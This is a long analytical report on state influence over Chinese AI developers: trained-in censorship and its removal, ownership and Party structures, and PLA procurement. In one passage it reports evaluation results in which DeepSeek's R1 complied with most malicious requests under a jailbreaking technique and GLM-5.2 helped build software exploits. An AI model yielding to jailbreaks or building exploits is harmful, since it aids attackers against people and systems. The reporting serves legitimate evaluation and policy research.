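Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on those prompts. The resulting model, R1-1776, evaded none of the 10,030 questions and matched R1's scores on reasoning benchmarks. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer nearly all the questions. GPT-4.1 judged those answers more accurate than R1-1776's in 58% of comparisons, so R1 had apparently learned the facts before it was trained not to state them.

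There is less evidence on 2026 models. CAISI published no censorship score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability, security and safeguards. The most relevant test comes from CTGT, a San Francisco AI company that trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the smaller model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American laboratories judged the answers. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the smaller one did not pick up the censorship. The company also sells distilled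 models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* summarises a Swedish-funded study by the China Media Project, which found that the influence does carry over into applications built on Chinese models. This is compatible with CTGT's finding, because an application that runs on the Chinese weights keeps any influence in them unless somebody trains it out, whereas CTGT's model learned only from a sample of answers, most of which may have had nothing to do with politics.

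Adding censorship to a model also takes little training data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on three mathematics and science tests hardly changed. It also began to evade questions on other Chinese topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. A large model might respond differently, but political training need not take much of a laboratory's time or make its models less capable.

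### Training data or orders

The main objection to reading these results as obedience is that models reflect the text they are trained on, and decades of censorship have left Chinese-language text short of some facts and full of official phrasing. A company could train a model on that text without any instruction from an official and still get answers that favour the Party.

*State media control influences large language models* (2026), an article in *Nature*, reports an experiment in which researchers gave an open-weight model extra pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from bulk text) on Chinese state-coordinated media. The model then gave more positive answers about China's leaders and political institutions. Commercial models also gave more positive answers when the researchers asked in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported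 that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which no Chinese regulator supervises, were also more favourable to Beijing when questioned in Chinese.

The objection most weakens CAISI's scores as evidence, because such data would produce agreement with the Party. Kimi scored high in Chinese and low in other languages. Slanted Chinese text would likely produce this pattern, but so would training the model mainly to satisfy a regulator who tests in Chinese, and CAISI's design cannot separate the two explanations.

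Training data is less likely to explain the refusals. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese text were the cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two groups of models shrank considerably on the 30 mildest questions, which were about subjects that Chinese search engines openly cover. This suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general.

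A third comparison is only suggestive. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least of the four, but its university origins might also explain this. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

The difference between DeepSeek's own models is the strongest answer to the objection. R1 and V3 share a base model pretrained on the same text, yet V3 evaded 13% of the questions that R1 evaded. Choosing questions that R1 had evaded exaggerates the gap, but R1 also evaded nearly every question in the second test, where the researchers had not selected questions this way. Much of R1's evasion must therefore come from later training, in which a company shapes how a model answers. Assuming both hosts ran the same weights, ASPI's comparison also rules out training data as the reason for the gap between hosts,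 but it cannot show whether Qwen's remaining refusals came from pretraining or later training.

Some of the slant that the objection attributes to the data is a result of regulation, because the state regulates the data too. The filing standard requires companies to check samples of their training data. The developers of WanJuan, a dataset from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that DeepSeek used for its image model, filtered it to match "mainstream Chinese values". During a 2025 campaign by the internet regulator, officials in Beijing reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources.

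### Control over answers and control over research

DeepSeek trained a model to avoid political topics and released its weights worldwide, although the Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. It could have filtered its Chinese app and released a model that avoided fewer such topics. Perhaps one model for every market was cheaper. Companies also have a practical reason to train the model rather than rely on a filter, because a crude filter blocks harmless material, as Alibaba's did with foreign protests, and the filing standard limits needless refusals. The tests do not show that an official chose the method.

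Chinese developers have put most of their effort into the subjects on which the internet regulator tests them, and have trained their models less thoroughly on dangers outside politics. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026 and refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software.

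The tests are strong evidence that the state vetoes and steers what models say, but almost no evidence that it controls research or capabilities. A laboratory under state command would train its models to avoid discussing Tiananmen, and so would a private company that wants its chatbot approved.

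## Ownership records and party committees

The Party-state can also influence a company from inside, as a shareholder or through the Party members on its staff. Shareholdings are much better documented than Party organisations, because Chinese companies must report their shareholders to a public registry. Most claims about Party organisations in the AI industry are based on a few large companies and one old statistic.

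### Who owns the five independents

WireScreen traced the owners of the five independent developers as of 6 August 2026. It calculated look-through ownership by following each chain of shareholders back to a person or a government body and multiplying the percentages along the way. If a city owns 30% of a fund that owns 10% of a company, the city's look-through stake is 3%.

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%, and the rest are Tencent's investment vehicle, funds, partnerships and a few individuals. No government body is on the register, but WireScreen found eighteen that hold a combined 18.1% of the company indirectly, through the funds. The national pension reserve has 7.4%, the Shenzhen finance bureau 2.7%, the central agency that manages state-owned enterprises 1.3%, and the city of Yangzhou 1%. Most of the others have a few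 tenths of a percent. The 18.1% excludes state enterprises (4.5%) and government-sponsored venture funds (3.6%), which WireScreen lists separately.

The 18.1% probably overstates the state's say in Moonshot, perhaps by a lot. A fund's manager usually casts the votes in the companies it buys into, and the investors who supply its money have none, so the Shenzhen finance bureau may own 2.7% of Moonshot's value and have no say in how it is run. The largest state holder is a pension reserve, which exists to earn a return. The eighteen bodies also answer to different governments, some of which compete with each other for AI companies. An official in Beijing who wanted something from Moonshot could in principle go through all eighteen, but contacting Yang directly would be quicker.

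WireScreen's figures for the other companies look quite different from Moonshot's:

| Company | Founders' economic stake | State's economic stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% | Founder; one state fund is the only outside voter |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds | Founder has a majority of the registered shares |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | The same eight are the largest bloc |
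| MiniMax | 22.7% | No figure | Founder had 72.1% at listing, through shares with extra votes |
| StepFun | Register out of date | State investors joined in January 2026; size unknown | Unknown |

The state may have money in MiniMax despite the gap in the company's row. *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds* (Wang, 2026) names MiniMax among the successful investments of a Shanghai government fund that invests through other funds, but gives no amount. The city's stake may be tiny, and it would be held through several layers of ownership, so only a look-through calculation could find it.

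Zhipu has taken state money more openly. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included an industrial fund owned by the city of Hangzhou, according to a Reuters report relayed in HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Zhipu, a Beijing company, said it would use the money to improve its GLM models and to serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, and the wider Yangtze delta. The city's investment apparently steered some of Zhipu's attention toward local customers, which affects where it sells its models more than what it researches.

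The main weakness of these figures is that Chinese filings cover only mainland companies. Most of the five developers began with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, in which founders and venture investors hold their shares. A mainland company beneath it employs the staff and holds the licences. WireScreen could see only the mainland company, except at MiniMax, whose foreign parent is listed. Yang's 51.8% and the state's 18.1% are therefore shares of Moonshot's Beijing company, and their shares of the whole group could be very different. The most obvious gap is Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, which reports have put anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%. Moonshot has confirmed none of these figures.

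Regulators have been pressing companies to give up these foreign structures. StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same before a Hong Kong listing. This step puts the whole company under Chinese corporate law and makes it easier for state funds, which mostly invest in yuan, to buy shares, though it doesn't by itself give the state any.

State money has also become more common across the industry. Fortune reported a count by PitchBook, a financial data company, in which government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The count includes deals in which the state invested only a small amount, so it does not measure the state's share of the money. Part of the change comes from foreign investors leaving. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that they took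 part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Founders who need very large sums now have fewer sources outside the state and the big platforms, which gives state funds more influence than the size of their stakes suggests.

### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek is the best test of that influence because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could afford to refuse outside investment. He funded the laboratory through his hedge fund until 2026. State funds had expressed interest by February 2025, according to CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds*, and officials reportedly screened potential investors that year. In April 2026, before any outsider had invested, Liang raised his direct holding from 1% to 34%. Including indirect holdings, he owned 84.29% of the company and controlled all the votes, according to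 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

The first reports of DeepSeek's first funding round made it look like a state takeover. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 6 May that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main chip investor, usually known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead the round. Two weeks later Fortune wrote as if the deal were done and the Chinese government had provided DeepSeek's first outside money.

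Liang himself was the largest investor in the round that closed in mid-June, putting in about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. The state investor was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a newer body with 60 billion yuan, rather than the Big Fund. The two are easy to confuse because the Big Fund's third phase helped set up the AI fund in January 2025. The early reports were right that a national fund wanted to invest, but wrong about its importance in the deal.

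In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, commercial investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, put their money into a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in the company. They have no voting rights and may not sell for five years. Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund invested directly and has voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* adds that the fund is also exempt from the lock-up.

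DeepSeek never announced the round, and Reuters could not verify its terms. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter analysis, puts the state fund's investment at about 1 billion yuan. A stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested through another fund implies that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reported. At that valuation, 1 billion yuan would buy 0.285% of the company, close to the 0.28% that WireScreen calculated from the registry. The size of the stake is therefore fairly certain, but the reports of special terms still rely on unnamed sources.

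With a 0.28% stake, the fund cannot outvote a founder who holds nearly all the other votes. The stake's practical value is probably access to information. Chinese company law lets direct shareholders read the charter, the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports. Investors in Liang's partnership do not have this right because they are not shareholders of DeepSeek. The fund may also have special rights in the charter, such as a veto over a sale, but no one has published such a clause. CIW treats the arrangement as a new template for state influence over AI companies. Another possible explanation, compatible with CIW's, is that a national fund may be unable or unwilling to commit public money for five years to a partnership run by a private founder.

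The investment was also small for the fund, at less than 2% of its 60 billion yuan. At a press conference on 19 October, an industry ministry official said the fund had already invested in a number of good projects, but did not name any or give a sum, according to 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the fund concentrates its money on a few chosen developers, which would be the clearest sign of allocation.

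### The second round

DeepSeek began looking for more money within weeks. It raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* in The Straits Times. On 22 October Reuters reported that the round was nearly complete, though the details could still change. The story, published in The Standard as *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, described many of the investors as state-backed.

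The registry confirmed the main point on 17 November, when a new partnership appeared among DeepSeek's shareholders. It holds 17.265% of the company and has 31 new outside partners. A firm in which Liang owns 99% manages the partnership, so the newcomers are again investors in a vehicle he controls. His own stake fell to an estimated 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. WireScreen's August figure was 81.6%. Press reports say DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, which the company has not confirmed. 世界新聞網's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* gives the valuation as 607.8 billion.

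State-backed investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first, according to figures from The Information relayed in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each, and China Telecom and the insurer China Life also took part. At the reported valuation, 27% of the round comes to about 4.6% of DeepSeek, which raised the state's economic stake from almost nothing to nearly 5% in five months.

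Voting rights in DeepSeek hardly changed after its second funding round. Most outside investors still have none, and the national fund remains the exception, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, which relays the Chinese outlet Guancha. DeepSeek vetted the applicants, left almost no room to negotiate and gave them limited information. Some state investors reportedly stayed out because of the deal's structure.

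Large state-owned companies accepted terms set by a private founder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state allocates money to DeepSeek. Liang's position may be exceptional, though, because more investors wanted DeepSeek's shares than could have them. StepFun or Zhipu could not have dictated such terms. DeepSeek may also become less independent as its costs rise. It is preparing to list in Shanghai, which requires the securities regulator's approval, so the state will be able to veto something the company badly wants. A prospectus would also reveal its charter, which should contain any special rights for the state fund. DeepSeek filed changes to the charter on 24 November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*.

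### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1%, that usually lets the holder veto certain decisions, such as the direction of investment or the appointment of executives, and often comes with a board seat. According to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), the Party proposed such "special management shares" in 2013 for state media companies that were bringing in private capital. The state later extended them to private internet companies.

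ByteDance is the best-known case. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund under the internet regulator, the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main mainland unit, which held licences for its Chinese video and news apps. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, a CAC official. TikTok has said the arrangement does not affect it, because it belongs to a different branch of the group. The CAC's investment fund has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, Cheng and Lim report.

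One director out of three can be outvoted on ordinary matters, so the strength of the ByteDance stake depends on veto clauses in the charter, which outsiders know mostly from press reports. No publicly known vote shows the director blocking a product or a budget, but that does not prove much, since a veto can deter proposals without being used.

The choice of subsidiaries is a better clue to the purpose of the golden shares. The regulator bought into units that run media and content businesses, and appointed directors who know about content. It did not buy into the parent companies, where founders decide strategy and budgets. Like the filing rules and the censorship tests, the golden shares suggest that the state cares a great deal about what the public reads. A director of one such unit has no automatic say over research elsewhere in the group.

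The state fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share because it is tiny but carries a vote that no other outside investor has. However, the holder is an industrial fund rather than the internet regulator, and DeepSeek has no news or video business to supervise. If the company's charter turns out to contain vetoes, the stake would be the first known golden share in an independent developer of frontier models.

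### Party organisations inside companies

The Party's constitution requires every workplace with three or more full members to form a Party organisation. The Company Law (Article 18 since the 2023 revision) repeats the rule for companies and requires them to support the organisation's activities, in practice with time, a room and some money. A small group forms a branch. A company with more than 100 members normally has a full Party committee, with branches beneath it. Employees sit on these bodies, and the secretary is often a senior manager, sometimes the founder. The organisation answers to the Party committee of its district or industrial park.

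In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. The Party constitution gives the Party organisation in a private company a weaker role, which is to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, lead the trade union and the Youth League, and protect the interests of everyone involved. Much of its daily work is study sessions, recruitment and volunteering. It also gives local officials a regular contact inside the company who can pass messages in both directions.

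About 7% of China's private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017, measured against the total of more than 27 million that Xi Jinping gave in a 2018 speech. Writers on Chinese business often cite 73%, a figure from the Party's statistical bulletin for the end of 2017. The bulletin listed 1.877 million private companies with a Party organisation, or 73.1% of the total, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. It must have left out about nine in ten private companies, presumably small firms with too few Party members to form one.

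The corrected figure matters less for frontier AI developers because they are among the larger firms. They recruit from elite universities, where Party membership is common, and even DeepSeek's small staff very probably includes the three members needed to form a branch. It is reasonable to assume that each developer has at least one branch, but the 73% figure does not measure what those branches do.

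Very little is public about Party organisations at the five independents, but more is known about those at the platforms. Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, describes elaborate internal Party organisations at Alibaba and Ant, which the companies rarely mention to investors. He finds ByteDance more opaque. Its Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, also served as its editor-in-chief, which again suggests that the Party's interest is in content.

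WireScreen found few Party members at the top of the industry. It examined profiles of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI compiled by the news magazine The Wire China in February 2025. Seven were Party members. Most of those were officials or directors of state laboratories, and only one was a chief executive. The profiles may miss members who don't disclose their membership, but they suggest that Party discipline, which binds only members, would reach few of the founders directly.

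The best statistical study of what Party organisations are formally allowed to do is Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), which examines the charters of listed Chinese companies through 2018. From 2015 the Party told state-owned enterprises to write its role into their charters. Roughly nine in ten state-owned companies adopted such clauses, compared with about 6% of private ones, which were not required to. The clauses ranged from general statements of support for Party work to rules that the board must consult the Party committee before major decisions. Private companies with political connections were more likely to adopt them than other private companies. The "signaling" in the title refers to this use of charter amendments as an easy way to show loyalty.

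The 73% and 6% figures together show that most sizeable private companies had a Party organisation in those years, but very few gave it a formal place in their decisions. Because the study relies on company charters, it misses informal influence such as phone calls. It also covers none of today's independent developers, which were not listed then. There is no comparable study of golden shares, which are too few and too poorly documented for statistical analysis. If DeepSeek publishes a prospectus, researchers could check whether at least one frontier developer's charter gives the Party a formal role.

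### Fused with the state, or only attached to it

Johnson covers much of the same material as Cheng and Lim but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that private companies under Xi are "fused with the party-state" and no longer private in any meaningful sense, and that shareholdings have little to do with this. In his account, the Party exerts control mainly through its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption and disloyalty among members, with support from state security bodies, the internet regulator and local governments. He says that party organisations inside the companies extend this influence into daily business, and that the Party uses the companies for propaganda, surveillance, defence and whatever else it needs.

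Johnson explains well why ownership percentages can mislead. A founder who holds 80% of a company but fears detention does not have 80% of the control. Investigators looking into bribery by officials can also detain private businesspeople who are not Party members. The evidence for fusion is weaker. Johnson claims in his summary that the presence of Party organisations in Alibaba, Ant and ByteDance corresponds with behaviour that serves the Party. But nearly every large Chinese company has a Party organisation, so there is no comparison group. The same behaviour could also come from ordinary fear of regulators. Johnson concedes, too, that the accuracy of his sources "cannot otherwise be independently verified".

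He made one prediction that has since been tested, that fused companies would be less innovative and less nimble. DeepSeek released R1 sixteen months later, and the independents have since stayed within about half a year of the American frontier with far less money. They might have done better still without the Party, but the prediction looks poor for this industry. A companion claim, that Xi wants the Party to become the main allocator of capital, does not fit DeepSeek's investor list.

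Cheng and Lim argue that the state acts as a non-controlling investor, using board seats and golden shares to influence strategy while leaving boards to run the companies. They gathered ownership data on 15 "AI national champions", companies that the science ministry chose between 2017 and 2019 to lead work on particular uses of AI. The state's stake in these companies averaged 6.17%.

Ten of the fifteen companies in Cheng and Lim's table have no state equity, and that average falls to 3.6% without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, which is at 41.6%. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns equity in only three of the companies, but their table shows five. The list dates from before ChatGPT. It includes an insurer and a tutoring company, and leaves out ByteDance and all five independents. Because the data cover each group's parent company, Alibaba and Tencent are listed at zero, although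 the paper reports state stakes in their subsidiaries.

Cheng and Lim also suggest that the state keeps its stakes small partly so that companies look independent to foreign regulators, especially American ones. If they are right, low state ownership is weaker evidence of a company's distance from the state, because one would expect small stakes whether the state had little influence or a good deal.

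Their case studies are more informative than the average, and one shows state involvement closer to research decisions than anything in the independents' records. The state-owned China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-technology company that also builds language models, and still held about 12% in 2021. As part of the deal, iFlytek created a strategy committee on its board to advise on long-term plans, major investments and research priorities, and China Mobile nominates one of the members. China Mobile also promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. The founders could presumably ignore the committee's advice, but it gives a state company a regular part in discussions of what to research.

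Founders' political ties are another channel of state influence. Cheng and Lim cite a study of the 100 largest private companies in China in which only five founders or controllers had no formal tie to the Party-state. Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have held seats in national political bodies. Such seats expose founders to official expectations but also give them access to lobby officials. Because nearly all of these companies have ties to the Party-state, the ties cannot explain why one company is more compliant than another.

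The two accounts differ mainly on whether a founder can say no and keep the company. DeepSeek's funding rounds are the best evidence that at least one founder can, on matters of money and voting rights, when investors are eager to buy in. They do not show that Liang could refuse the security services or the CAC, which nobody has tested in public. Cheng and Lim's account fits the shareholding evidence better, but Johnson's is a reminder that shareholding is the easiest part of control to measure and perhaps the least used.

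Current records suggest that the state can steer most of these companies and probably has a veto in some of their content subsidiaries. Its influence is strongest over weaker developers that needed the money local funds supplied. The state also allocates some capital, but at DeepSeek the founder decided who could invest and on what terms. Neither the filings nor the published work on Party organisations shows that the state commands any of these companies.

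## What military procurement records show

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. Because of it, American officials often assume that Chinese AI companies have no choice about working for the army. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchases, so researchers can compare the policy with what the army has bought and from whom.

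### What military-civil fusion asks of companies

China's policy of military-civil fusion has roots that predate Xi Jinping's rule. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. He called this civil-military integration. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi later made it a national strategy with a central commission to oversee it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) explains that Xi also wants the army to benefit, by getting civilian technology faster and having a choice of suppliers beyond the old state conglomerates.

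Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and see no change in the goals. One plausible reason is that the label began to cause problems abroad. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to deny visas to Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in the strategy, which gave universities a reason to stop advertising their part in it.

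Observers dispute whether China's military-civil fusion policy compels companies to take part or invites them to. Mike Pence, then vice president, said that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a think-tank brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment, but it was to the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among seven strategies. The national legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 but had not passed one when the brief appeared. Chinese experts were complaining that the policy lacked legal backing, which suggests that companies had no legal duty to take part.

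Kania and Laskai think the Party-state does not need the intelligence law, or any other law, to make a single company hand over an invention. But they argue that coercion cannot build an arms industry, because a complex weapon needs thousands of willing suppliers. Officials therefore rely mostly on investment funds, research parks and easier access to contracts. Few companies had responded by 2019, when Chinese experts estimated that 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010.

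The brief also gives examples of companies complying reluctantly. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then delivered it in paper form, which made it much harder to use.

These figures predate the AI boom, and Kania's emphasis has since shifted. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a congressional commission, calls the policy "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. This is compatible with the earlier brief, since a policy can be important and still work mainly through incentives. Some press coverage still describes the policy as compulsory. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) says that Beijing "mandates" private cooperation with the armed forces. Kania and Laskai make the stronger legal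 argument, but they concede enough about informal pressure that the absence of a legal mandate cannot settle how free a company is.

According to the brief, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences they needed for the most sensitive military work. If that rule still holds, an independent frontier developer that gives up its foreign holding company, as StepFun has, also removes an obstacle to working for the army.

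### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a much larger set, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of AI is broad, covering language models and image recognition but also drones, virtual-reality trainers, logistics systems and factory robots.

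Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents where the subsidiary named one. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts and sorted them by self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value | Average contract |
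|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state owner | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The 40 and the 410 follow by arithmetic from the study's other numbers, and the values cover only notices that state one.)

Companies that report no state owner make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers and won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned or were research institutions with defence ties. They include China Electronics Technology Group, a military electronics conglomerate, with 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 92. The army now buys from a wider range of suppliers, but it still gives its larger AI contracts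 to its traditional ones.

Reporting no state owner is weak evidence that a company is private. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, reports none, but a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily. It has sold a complete combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, though the PLA used to buy such drones only from state firms. The look-through method that WireScreen applied to the independents would probably move many such companies out of the bottom row. McFaul and colleagues say that many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

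The frontier developers are hard to find in these records. Only one company in the bottom row, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more contracts. Its work for the PLA included a speech-processing and translation system and a decision aid. iFlytek, which gave China Mobile a seat on its strategy committee, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but to a group of its own executives. The case combines military sales with an unusually close state shareholder, but one company is too few to show that either led to the other.

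Alibaba and DeepSeek both have their headquarters in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province. Of the 331 organisations that McFaul and colleagues could locate, only five were in Zhejiang, compared with 97 in Beijing. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones. Tsinghua is a shareholder in Zhipu, but a professor's contract with the army is not evidence of what Zhipu's engineers are doing.

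### What the sums imply

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 give a value, totaling $535.5 million. That is an average of about $256,000 per contract, enough to pay a small team for a year or so. It would buy a prototype, a study, or the adaptation of an existing model to one task, but would cover little of the cost of training a new frontier model.

The 243 companies with no reported state owner earned $100.8 million from these contracts over two years, a little less than Z.ai earned in 2025. Contracts this small give the army no financial hold over Alibaba or ByteDance, but they can give it one over the small firms that make up most of the list, since 208 of these companies had less than $10 million in registered capital. McFaul and colleagues add that a public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher margins, and that registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.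 These benefits help explain why thousands of organisations bid for such small amounts.

Contract values vary around the average. A research institute under China Electronics Technology Group won a $5.1 million contract for a system that gathers and applies large amounts of data. About a quarter of the notices list no value.

The larger difficulty is that the dataset includes only public notices and no classified documents. McFaul and colleagues say it almost certainly understates what the army buys. The PLA may already direct the frontier developers through secret contracts, but the lack of public records is not evidence that it does. At most, the public notices can rule out a large, open trade between the army and these companies in 2023 and 2024.

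The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023 (the study reports 16%, which doesn't match its own counts). The data end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's release of R1 changed what the army could get for free.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants before awarding a contract, contain more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also written for CSET, examined more than 9,000 of them from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

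The PLA wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, tools to find American ships and submarines, deepfake generators and detectors, and systems that recognise people by their walk. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for "large foundation models" that work together on video, speech, text and code. The PLA is particularly interested in software that advises commanders, because such software might make up for weaknesses it sees in its officer corps.

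Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiment and rapid prototyping. They also think the requests are so specific because the PLA hopes to attract commercial companies that have never worked for it. On that reading, the PLA was behaving like a customer in an unfamiliar market. It would have less reason to advertise if it could assign the work to Alibaba's best engineers. But the PLA publishes requests when it needs to look for suppliers, so they cannot show how it gets work done when it already knows whom it wants.

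Other researchers cannot easily check these findings. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests because of their sensitivity. They also chose not to count requests by type, so their account shows the range of the army's interests better than its priorities.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers began to find the company's name in military documents. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation article by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau, reports dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in half a year, so DeepSeek's share was tiny. Cheung and Lau argue that it still matters because few notices concern military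 AI at all, and those that do often name DeepSeek. They add that PLA experts discuss DeepSeek as an architecture to build into the army's whole chain of command and intelligence. Pilots are under way in some places, but much of what the article describes consists of proposals in military journals.

Reuters looked into the same material and found DeepSeek in fewer tenders, about a dozen from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News (2025). The projects it examined included robot dogs that operate in packs and drone swarms that track targets on their own. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to its report in the Taipei Times (2025). The difference between its count and Jamestown's dozens may be due to which documents each could still open.

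Besides DeepSeek's models, the PLA has sought to deploy models from Alibaba and iFlytek, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on CSET's collection. Stressing how useful Chinese models are to the army supports the paper's case for chip controls, but the requests themselves are unsurprising.

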